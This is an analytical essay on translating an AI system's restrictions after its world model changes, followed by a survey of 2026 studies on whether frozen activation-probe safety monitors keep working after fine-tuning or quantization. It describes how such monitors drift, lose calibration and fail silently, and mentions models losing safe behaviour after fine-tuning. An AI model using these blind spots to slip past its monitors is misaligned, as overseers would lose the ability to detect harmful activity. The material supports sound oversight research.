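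If the refactoring equation were the only test, every new object would produce a split. Even when the new object is a completely ordinary rube, "no red objects except this one" satisfies the equation, because the equation covers only the old objects. Armstrong therefore counts only *natural* refactorings, which match R∘q at least approximately and have a simple definition in terms of the model's features. He calls a refinement *splintering* if it leaves R without a unique natural refactoring.

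### Five kinds of change

A single revision to the world model can split one restriction and leave another unchanged, so a developer has to classify the revision separately for each restriction.

1. Find q. Run the parent's model and the updated successor on the same recordings, and note which new states occur where each old state did. (The comparison should start from the parent's model, since two steps that each look natural can together hide a split.)
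2. Check that the new model can still express the difference between the forbidden states and the permitted ones. If it can't, the restriction relies on a lost concept.
3. If q pairs all the old and new states one to one, the revision has changed only the probabilities or the way the model labels its states.
4. Otherwise, list the descriptions that fitted the forbidden states, and no others, in the parent's model.
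5. Apply each description to every state that the new model treats as possible. If the verdicts always match, the added detail is harmless. If they differ anywhere, the restriction has split, and the developer should record the states on which they differ.

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Better probabilities | The successor learns that its wheels slip on one move in fifty | Keep the translation and recalculate the risk of each plan |
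| New coordinates | The successor numbers the squares from the right | Compute a new φ |
| Harmless detail | The model starts to track whether the corridor light is on | Have φ ignore the light |
| Split | The successor finds an alcove beyond the last square | Decide which squares the rule should cover |
| Lost concept | A rule limits speed through the ether, which doesn't exist | Retire the rule, or replace it with one that serves the same purpose |

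New coordinates are probably far more common than changes as dramatic as the loss of the ether. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopaedia-style article on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make diamonds. Such an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

Harmless detail is also common, for a reason Papineau (1996) gives in *Theory-Dependent Terms* when discussing scientific words. One might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, as things that come in a different species for each element, or as things that combine in simple whole-number ratios. The same things satisfy all three definitions, so nobody has to say which is the real one. Papineau argues that such imprecision is normally harmless, and that a definition needs tightening only when it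 leaves unsettled what the word refers to. For restrictions, this means that the parent's designers didn't have to foresee every way in which "right end" might become ambiguous, but somebody does have to notice when it has.

### An alcove beyond the last square

Suppose, for simplicity, that the parent and the successor both modelled the corridor as five squares, with the right end at square 5. The camera above square 5 then records a cleaning machine rolling right, through what turns out to be a curtain, into an alcove. The successor adds the alcove to its model as square 6. The successor's end sensor responds to a strip on the floor of square 5, so the model predicts that the sensor will read "neither" in the alcove.

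"The right end" used to mean both "where the end sensor fires" and "where no further move right is possible". In a corridor without an alcove, these are the same square, and q maps each square of such a corridor to its old counterpart. A corridor with an alcove has no old counterpart, so both readings are refactorings and easy to define.

| Reading | Square 5 | Alcove | Squares open to a robot starting from the left |
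|---|---|---|---|
| The end sensor fires | forbids | permits | 1 to 4 |
| No further move right is possible | permits | forbids | 1 to 5 |
| Forbid whatever either reading forbids | forbids | forbids | 1 to 4 |

Under the sensor reading, the robot may enter the alcove but can't reach it, because the only way in is across square 5. Forbidding both squares therefore restricts a robot that starts from the left no more than the sensor reading does. The other reading would let the robot use square 5, which would matter if someone wanted it to fetch a parcel from there. But the robot had never been allowed on square 5, so forbidding both squares takes away nothing it had before. That makes the double ban a reasonable stopgap until somebody makes a decision.

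A double ban can still leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a technician repairs the robot and sets it down in the alcove. Moving right leaves it where it is, and moving left takes it to square 5, so every available action breaks the rule. The ban therefore needs an exception that lets the robot leave. Broad bans also rule out more states as the number of readings grows. If ten readings each independently forbade a tenth of the new states, a robot that obeyed all of them would be barred from about 65% of those states.

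Enforcing only what both readings forbid would be worse. Both permit squares 1 to 4, and they forbid no square in common, so the restriction would vanish.

De Blanc's search wouldn't flag any of this. It matches sensor readings, so it would favour the sensor's version of "right end" and return a map without indicating that there was a choice to make. A developer who relies on the search has to list the possible meanings of "right end" separately.

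The purpose in the source record may settle the matter. If the rule exists because people come through a door on the right, the developer can check the camera recordings to see where they walk. If they cross both squares, the successor should keep off both. In that case the designers had a definite aim but hadn't spelled it out for corridors with alcoves. If nobody ever had a view that covers the new state, asking more about what the designers meant won't help, and someone has to make a new decision.

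### The restriction limits the evidence

The successor is unlikely to discover the split on its own. As long as it obeys the rule, it never stands on square 5 or tries to move right from there. Its records come from squares 1 to 4, which both readings permit, so even years of work would give it no reason to separate the two readings. Because of the same gap, an update to the model's probabilities may improve predictions on the squares the robot visits but worsen them on the squares it avoids, and a test on ordinary working data wouldn't show the decline.

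Recordings from other sources can help, even if nobody has labelled them "permitted" or "forbidden". In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a task that his team used to study this. Each training image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an image classifier could rely on any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. If the new images instead mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter.

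In the same way, one unlabelled recording of the cleaning machine is enough to show that the end sensor's strip and the end of the corridor are in different places, but it doesn't show which of them the rule should follow. A developer could look for such cases in recordings from cameras and other machines, or let the robot visit square 5 under supervision while the door is locked.

### Mass after relativity

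Scientific terms provide a test of the scheme, because philosophers have argued for decades about what happens to them when theories change. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) discusses the word "mass". Newtonian physics has one quantity called mass, while special relativity has two: *rest mass*, also called proper mass, which is the same at every speed, and *relativistic mass*, which is momentum divided by velocity and grows as an object speeds up. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field concluded that the Newtonian word doesn't determinately refer to either quantity but *partially refers* to both.

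Field explains the idea with an example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, so "heavier than" could mean either "more massive than" or "weighing more than". If object A has both more mass and more weight than object B, then A is determinately heavier. But if A is on the moon and B is on the earth, A may have more mass and less weight. Field thinks there is then no fact of the matter about whether A is heavier in the old sense.

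Suppose a Newtonian parent left the rule "no particle in this chamber may have a mass above 1.2 units", and the chamber contains a particle with a rest mass of 1 unit. Its relativistic mass is 1/√(1 − v²) units, where v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Whether "mass" is read as rest mass or relativistic mass, the rule permits the particle up to about 55% of the speed of light. Above that speed, only the rest-mass reading permits it. At 60%, for example, its relativistic mass is 1.25 units.

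At 300 metres per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in ten trillion, so in a workshop where nothing moves faster, the detail added by the relativistic model is harmless for almost any rule about mass. If someone installs a particle accelerator, the same rule splits, even though the successor's physics hasn't changed. A classification therefore holds only for the range of states the successor can reach, and that range should be recorded with it.

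Field's account also shows how much of a split restriction survives. Where all the readings agree on whether a state is forbidden, the old verdict carries over automatically, and only the states on which they differ need a decision. For the particle, that leaves a narrow question about high speeds. The alcove is harder because the whole prohibition depends on the decision.

Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word always has an exact boundary, even if nobody can find out where it is. On that view, the parent's "right end" meant one of the two squares. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* rejects this view, but the dispute may matter less for restrictions than it seems. If nobody can discover which square the parent meant, a developer can't use that fact, and someone still has to choose one.

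Some indeterminacy is harmless. The same paper describes a community that developed complex numbers independently and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". Nothing determines which of them is our i, but this doesn't matter because swapping i and −i preserves every mathematical truth. In the tank example, neither model distinguishes water from acid, but opening the wrong tank could hurt someone. A symmetry between models is therefore safe to ignore only if the outcomes are also equally acceptable.

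### When the old concept has no counterpart

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether. A rule from that period might have been "keep the probe's speed through the ether below 30 kilometres per second". Modern physics has no such speed. Two situations that differed only in that speed would be the same situation in the new model, so the change isn't a refinement and q cannot be applied.

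The rule may still have had a purpose. Armstrong notes in the AXRP interview that abandoning the ether didn't make all the physics based on it completely wrong. Physicists carried the results over into a new framework. If the designers feared that friction with the ether would overheat the probe, a limit on the probe's temperature would serve the same purpose. If they only wanted to keep the ether undisturbed, the rule can be dropped.

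It can be hard to tell whether a concept has no counterpart. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and that air saturated with it put out flames. Papineau says that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) is more generous. It presents a theorem that, under natural conditions, the expressions responsible for an old theory's success in some domain correspond to expressions in its successor, and phlogiston is one of its two illustrations.

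Both views fit a rule that keeps people out of rooms where the air is saturated with phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but the rooms that chemists described this way do. They have too little oxygen to keep a flame burning, and they are just as dangerous as the chemists thought. A developer shouldn't drop a restriction merely because one of its words turns out to refer to nothing, since the states that the parent classified as forbidden may still have something important in common.

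### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

In the Arbital article, the diamond-making AI at first treats carbon atoms as basic objects, then discovers that they have nuclei with six protons. The AI could easily redefine carbon if every carbon nucleus also had six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old concept doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count, which depends on what the diamonds are for.

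The stakes are low in the carbon case. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that people should care a lot about it. Suppose the parent's rule is "never harm a person", and the successor models minds as collections of parts and abilities. Someone then has to define "person" in those terms. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans, some empathy and some ability to plan, but no recursive language. The rule therefore protects them if the definition requires only planning and empathy, but not if it requires recursive language.

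Knowing all the facts about chimpanzees would not settle the question. An engineer who picked the definition easiest to compute would have decided a moral question, possibly without noticing. This seems to be the most serious risk in treating re-translation as routine maintenance.

Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the edge cases. The formal part is to carry "carbon" over to at least carbon-12 and to identify the cases that need a ruling. The same division works for the rule about persons. The successor can keep protecting every typical human while it waits for someone with the authority to rule on chimpanzees. The article also advises against having the AI pursue a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. A threshold on φ would have much the same fault, because it would treat a disagreement about values as a probability and then round it.

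### Where the line is unclear

The carbon example also shows that the same discovery can fall under different headings, depending on what the concept means. If "carbon" means "whatever forms these bonds", discovering nuclei only adds harmless detail. If the atom's weight might matter, the concept splits over carbon-14. If carbon atoms have to be fundamental, nothing counts as carbon. Arbital describes an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. Faced with quantum experiments, it would conclude that a giant computer made of such atoms was simulating the results, and try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. The procedure above can't rule out such readings by itself. Whoever lists the descriptions has already made some judgements about which are reasonable.

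Armstrong's definition relies on a similar judgement, because it doesn't define "simply". If simplicity is measured by the length of a definition, it depends on the features available. Suppose a parent that worked only at 20°C and above left a rule against temperatures over 30°C. The shortest version of the rule is "no higher than 30" if the successor's model has a feature for temperature, but if the model records only how far the temperature is from 20°C, it is "no more than 10 degrees away", which also forbids 5°C. Simplicity can also mislead when an exception is correct. If a factory keeps one rube in a display case for visitors, a sorting robot should leave it there, even though the exception makes its instructions longer.

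The definition also doesn't specify how closely a refactoring has to match the old function, or how different two refactorings must be to count as a split. Armstrong treats these as matters of degree. In the AXRP interview, he places all changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology. He also says that inertial mass didn't really have several possible continuations in relativity, though he allows that physicists may have discarded some along the way. Field counts two continuations. If Armstrong and Field can disagree about such a well-studied concept, a developer shouldn't expect an automatic test to sort every revision correctly.

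Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers an explanation for disagreements of this kind. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. The bag must hold ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its reference despite errors if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. On this view, Newton and Einstein both meant the actual mass of the moon, despite their different theories. But if possible meanings lie as close together as the points on a line, the slightest change in theory shifts the reference. Norton thinks that realists about science tend to assume meanings are sparse and antirealists tend to assume they are dense, and he expects no resolution while they differ on that.

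Learned world models look more like the second picture. When a state is a list of 384 numbers, moving the boundary of a forbidden region slightly can always produce another candidate that fits the old cases. Most of those candidates will differ only on states that never occur, so a workable test has to ignore some differences. The developer should decide how much difference to tolerate based on how much harm a wrong verdict could do.

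Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of reference that would sort these changes. According to Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, theories that fix a word's reference by description can't explain how reference survives a change of theory. Rival theories fix reference by a causal link to the thing named, and their critics say this makes reference too easy. According to a comment on the Arbital article, the problem is less serious for systems that learn their concepts, because whatever process first taught an AI what a programmer is could teach it again under a new physics. That seems right for new coordinates and for much harmless detail. It doesn't help with the alcove, because a system that relearned "right end" from the old recordings would find that both readings fit them perfectly.

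The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that rival theories can lack a common language into which both translate fully. He thought this ruled out translating with a manual that specifies what to substitute for each phrase, but not the work of professional translators. The five kinds of change divide in roughly the same way, into those that substitution can handle and those that need judgment. When a developer can't tell harmless detail from a split, it is safer to assume a split, because a missed split can allow a forbidden state without any error message, while a false alarm takes up somebody's time. But this produces more questions, and people who have to answer too many of them will eventually stop reading them carefully.

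## What happens to fixed concept detectors when a language model is updated

Developers sometimes fit a detector to a language model's internal states and keep using it after the model changes. This is similar, on a small scale, to handing a restriction from one AI system to its successor and following it through years of further training, which nobody has yet done. Several researchers measured in 2026 how well the detectors keep working, and their results give a rough idea of how often a translated restriction might stop being valid and what it would take to repair it.

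Such a detector is an *activation probe*. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, usually a few thousand for each word or part of a word. To build a probe, a developer picks a layer, runs hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts through the model, and fits a formula that predicts the labels from the activations. The formula is usually a linear score, w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold T. Probes take little compute to run, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) notes that some public AI services already use them against misuse.

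The labels express a concept in human terms, such as "harmful request", and the probe translates it into one model's activations. If the developer updates the model but leaves w, b and T unchanged, the probe is *frozen*, and the translation is not redone. The labelled prompts correspond to the labelled cases in a source record, and fitting a new probe corresponds to re-translation. The analogy is partial because a probe raises an alarm, whereas a restriction is supposed to shape what the system plans, and because most of these probes classify a prompt rather than a predicted outcome. But researchers can run the same prompts through a model before and after an update and count what changed, which nobody can yet do for the restrictions of an advanced agent.

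### Ranking and threshold

*AUC*, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold doesn't affect it.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Both depend on T. A developer typically scores a collection of harmless prompts and sets T so that only 1% of them score T or higher.

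An update can make a probe's threshold unusable without changing its AUC. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The AUC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does, but the old threshold now flags 15% of the harmless prompts and 83% of the harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1.3 instead, the old threshold flags almost no harmless prompts and only 5% of the harmful ones.

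Adding the same amount to every score can break a restriction without affecting a goal. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the same one if every score rises by 1.3, but a restriction depends on a cutoff, and the rise can move plans across it.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four sets of probes, which Duan calls monitors, covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between requests a model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them. The tests covered twelve kinds of update and six layers, with five probes per layer, each fitted to a different sample of the training prompts. Some combinations had no public model, which left 2,520 *cells*, each a single probe before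 and after a single update.

Five of the updates were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were forms of *fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights that a developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same training on a quantized model.

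| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

According to Duan, the contrast arises because engineers design quantization, unlike fine-tuning, to keep the model's outputs the same, and this seems to keep the activations nearly the same too. Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

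The concept mattered about as much as the update. Across all twelve updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These percentages include quantization, which caused only 16 of the study's 768 drops of that size. Among the fine-tuned cells alone, the AUC must therefore have fallen that much in at least 344 of the 420 cells for personal information (82%) and in at most 12% of the cells for refusal.

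Two of the seven fine-tuning runs taught the model to remove personal information from text, which may account for part of the gap. But other runs trained refusal directly, and the refusal probes still worked well, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade its detector. Duan also suggests that personal information is a narrow concept, since the positive and negative texts are otherwise alike, and that fine-tuning may displace narrow concepts more easily than broad ones. This fits loosely with the theorem about natural latents, because a request's harmfulness usually shows in several parts of the text, whereas a phone number may appear only once, so less of the text helps keep its representation stable.

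The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because they come from only two models and one monitor was built from artificial templates. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is wide enough that it probably will carry over.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

A fall in AUC could mean that the model has lost the distinction or that it now represents it differently. To find out which, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so in most cases the updated model still represented the concept, but in a way that the old probe's weights no longer matched.

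Fitting a new probe requires labelled prompts. Duan also tried *realignment*, a repair that needs only unlabelled prompts. Duan ran each prompt through both the old model and the updated one, and used the resulting pairs of activation lists to fit a map A that turns new activations into old ones. The old probe h then classifies A(x) in place of the new activations x.

The result, h∘A, has the same form as c∘φ, but A is much easier to find than de Blanc's φ. De Blanc had to infer which states correspond from the structure of the two models, whereas here the same prompt can be run through both, so each prompt gives a pair of matching activations for fitting A. The same A also works for every probe at that layer. However, the developer needs the old model, or at least its saved activations for a set of prompts, which is another reason to keep a running copy in the source record.

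Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105 the frozen probe was still good enough, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but most repairs did far better. For personal information, the AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched each prompt with the wrong partner, the probes got worse.

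*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) summarises less encouraging results from an anonymous paper, *Fighting the Drift*, which reuses probes across the training stages of two other models. Realignment closed much of the gap there, but it sometimes levelled off below the performance of a newly fitted probe and sometimes did worse than no repair.

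Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the problem by defining the probe in terms that an update is less likely to disturb. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe every new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor. If an update rotates all the activations in the same way, the angles don't change. De Blanc similarly wanted a map that depends on structure and not on the names of states. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models, their anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones.

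Anchored probes can work even on a model from a different developer. They transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whereas ordinary probes did no better than chance, even though the two models' activation lists have the same length. But a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored only 52 out of 100 (50 is chance) when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 78, so the information was present in the model's activations and the translation failed to carry it over.

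### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Duan judged probes mainly by AUC. Shire and Kim studied what happens to the threshold when a model is updated. They used 16 pairs of public models in which one is an update of the other. They tested two pairs on two datasets and the rest on one, giving 18 pair-dataset combinations, or cells. For each older model, they trained a probe for harmful prompts at the layer where it worked best and set the threshold T so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model, and counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

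Eleven of the 18 cells were damaged. In the worst cell, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC there fell by 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any other cell. The table shows five of the 18 cells. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
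|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, example-trained to preference-trained | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

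(The multipliers average the ratio over many random splits of the prompts, so the first is a little higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

In ten of the damaged cells, the probe became too strict, which is a nuisance for users but catches more harmful prompts. In the last row, it became too lax and missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts. Readers can't tell from the AUC which change occurred, or whether either did. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes is stale.

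Shire and Kim then looked at 156 cells across many layers of the first group of updates. A rule based on the AUC caught 1.9% of the damaged cells. Comparing the old and new activations directly was no more reliable. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure never fell below 0.993 out of 1 at any layer, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

Their own method, the *estimated-rate check*, caught 91.8% of the damaged cells and correctly cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones. The developer takes the stored harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The developer then works out what share of a bell curve with those values would lie above T. The check raises an alarm if that share has doubled or halved. Counting how many of the stored prompts now reach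 T did about as well, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%, but unlike the estimate, it depends on a handful of prompts near the threshold.

The check works because most of the damage comes from two changes in the detector's scores on harmless inputs: a shift in the scores and a change in their spread. In a second group of updates, these two changes together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells. However, the rate had barely changed in many of those cells. Among the 22 where it had changed more, the two together were that accurate in 77% of cells, and the shift alone in only 41%.

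### What each repair restores

The simplest repair for a displaced threshold is to reset it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first group and chose a new T from their scores. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, however. In the worst Mistral cell, the new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

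Realignment did less well by this measure. Shire and Kim fitted the map in two ways, since Duan's paper doesn't specify one. A *ridge* map is an ordinary regression that penalises large coefficients, and a *Procrustes* map can only rotate or reflect. The AUC was already good before realignment and stayed good with both maps. With the old threshold, however, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates they tried with the ridge map, and in 13 with the Procrustes map. The ridge map may have failed because regression pulls its predictions towards the average. That barely affects the order of the scores, but a 1% threshold depends on the few harmless prompts that score far above the rest.

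Duan's 111 repairs are consistent with these failures. Duan showed that a map can restore the order in which a probe ranks prompts, and Shire and Kim showed that the old threshold may still be wrong afterwards. In the corridor, the old probability threshold may likewise not suit a newly computed φ. A stale detector may need a new map, a new threshold or both, and a developer who measures only the AUC won't find out whether the threshold needs changing.

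The ranking broke often in one study and hardly ever in the other, and this difference remains unexplained. Duan tested probes at six fixed layers, using the activations at the last position in the prompt. Shire and Kim mostly used the best layer and averaged over many positions, and at other layers they found larger drops in AUC, of up to 0.106. The choice of layers and positions may explain part of the difference, but the models, data and training also differed. Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs lowered the AUC by a median of about 0.009, roughly a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA, and they say they can't account for the difference.

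It is also uncertain which updates damage thresholds most. Eight of the nine cells in Shire and Kim's first group were damaged, compared with three of the nine in the second. The first group consists mostly of updates from base to instruct models, but its prompts were also in a different format, which might be responsible. *The Base Case* (2026), another anonymous paper that Shire and Kim summarise, provides similar evidence from different models. Its probes kept their rankings while a threshold set for 5% drifted, and the drift was smaller when the model had already been instruction-trained. Setting the threshold again worked only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones.

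The content of the training seems to matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one version of a Mistral model on general instructions and another on data about safe and unsafe answers. On a logarithmic scale, the detectors' false-positive rate was over five times as far from its target with the safety data as with the general instructions. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, when the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 100 steps, it was about 10 times its target. They ran each version once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, training a model to be safer may disrupt the detectors meant to monitor it.

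### Large movements and small losses

How far a model's activations move during an update is a poor guide to whether fixed probes will still work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on four base models and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model that had learned to reason from about 800,000 examples written with another model. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on the main set of test prompts, the frozen probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027, and the largest changes were improvements.

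A linear probe's score depends only on movement along w, so activations can change a lot in other directions without affecting it. If only the angle had mattered, a 30-degree turn would have left 87% of the separation between the two classes. The probes kept between 88% and 98% of it on the reasoning models. Their threshold was less reliable, as Shire and Kim's results would suggest. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

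Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a simulation. They trained a classifier for toxic comments on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces for whole texts. They added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. A noise level of 0.02 cut the classifier's AUC from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

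They equate this noise with a turn of about one degree, but their formula implies about 30 degrees, because noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.6, and the embedding has length 1. They also report that adding one fixed vector to every embedding does similar harm. This is hard to understand, because for a linear classifier it adds nearly the same amount to every score and should leave the order of the scores almost unchanged.

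Even at 30 degrees, noise and real training have different effects. Tsatsos found that training on reasoning examples turned the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, and the probes still worked. Real training tends to move similar prompts together, whereas noise moves each one independently and mixes the classes up in a way that no new probe could undo. Sahoo and colleagues' simulation therefore models lost information rather than a concept in new coordinates, and they warn in an appendix that real updates may behave differently.

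One finding probably does carry over. While the classifier was failing, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier reports high confidence whenever a score is far from the boundary, even if it is on the wrong side. A stale detector therefore gives no warning that it is failing, just as the translated rule forbids the wrong end of the corridor without producing an error message.

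### When in training the concepts move

OLMo 3 is useful for this question because its developers release versions from many points in its training. In an exploratory study of 39 such versions, Maruyama and Pace computed the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in each. The directions fall into three blocks: early training, late training up to the base model, and the versions after it. Directions are more similar within a block than between blocks, and they change especially sharply when supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) begins.

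*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found almost the same pattern for a different concept, whether the model appears to recognise that someone is testing it. The direction turned by less than 4 degrees through the stages after supervised fine-tuning, but between the base model and those later versions it turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly fitted probes for true statements made fewer errors on OLMo 3 after this training than before it, however many labels they were fitted on, so a large turn doesn't mean that a concept has become harder to detect.

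Maruyama and Pace also tested old directions on later versions of the model. Directions from the first 1,000 or 10,000 training steps worked until the base model was complete and then deteriorated, while those from about 80,000 steps onwards worked on all the later versions. A translation made while the successor's concepts are still forming may therefore need replacing sooner, though this evidence comes from one model.

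Their study also gives a reason to distrust a high AUC. On the original test prompts, the AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, because the harmful prompts used different words from the harmless ones. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts in other vocabulary, the early AUC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. A probe that tracks alarming words may keep its AUC through every update even though it was a poor translation of "harmful" from the start.

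A concept may also stay in the same place in the model while its function changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a dictionary of simpler features that people can often interpret. Dictionaries built for base models also described the chat models' activations reasonably well, but individual features had become active on different inputs. Some base-model features came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and the researchers confirmed by intervening on them that they help produce refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts more than it adds new ones.

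Suppose a developer writes a restriction that refers to one of these features by its position in the dictionary and its old description. After fine-tuning, the feature still returns a value, but the description no longer fits. Checking that the dictionary still works would not reveal this, so the developer would have to look again at which inputs activate the feature.

### Safe behaviour is a separate matter

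Research on whether a model remains safe after further training can be mistaken for evidence about whether fixed concept detectors still work. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* reports that safe behaviour is not stable when developers adapt models in ordinary ways. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Yisen Wang argues that such training masks a model's safety without erasing it, and that a small amount of further training on harmful prompts can restore it. The two claims are compatible, since a model can behave badly while retaining what it needs to behave well.

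Both concern the model's behaviour, and neither tests a frozen detector. Behaviour and detectors can each change without the other. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers at twelve points in its training. On one test the rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% for one of the final versions, but it rose temporarily when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. The directions in the other OLMo 3 studies hardly moved during that stage. According to another anonymous paper that Shire and Kim cite, a harm probe that keeps its AUC on a compressed model does not guarantee that the model still refuses harmful requests.

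### What the old labels cannot reveal

These studies mostly measured new coordinates, one of the five kinds of change to a world model. The updated models still represented the concept, but in a different place, and a new probe or a suitable map could find it again, usually with little effort. For updates of this sort, the analogy supports translating restrictions repeatedly and resetting the threshold each time.

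This evidence supports much less about deeper changes. The updates were small compared with the difference between a parent and a successor that describes the world in other terms, and none of them taught a model that one of its old categories was mistaken. Transfer between models from different developers is stronger evidence, but those models presumably learned from similar kinds of human writing.

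Another limit is that Duan used the same labelled prompts before and after each update. A refitted probe that recovers 98% of the lost AUC therefore shows only that the model can still tell the old cases apart. When a concept splits, as "right end" did over the alcove, all its readings give the same labels for the old cases, so those cases can't show which reading the probe follows.

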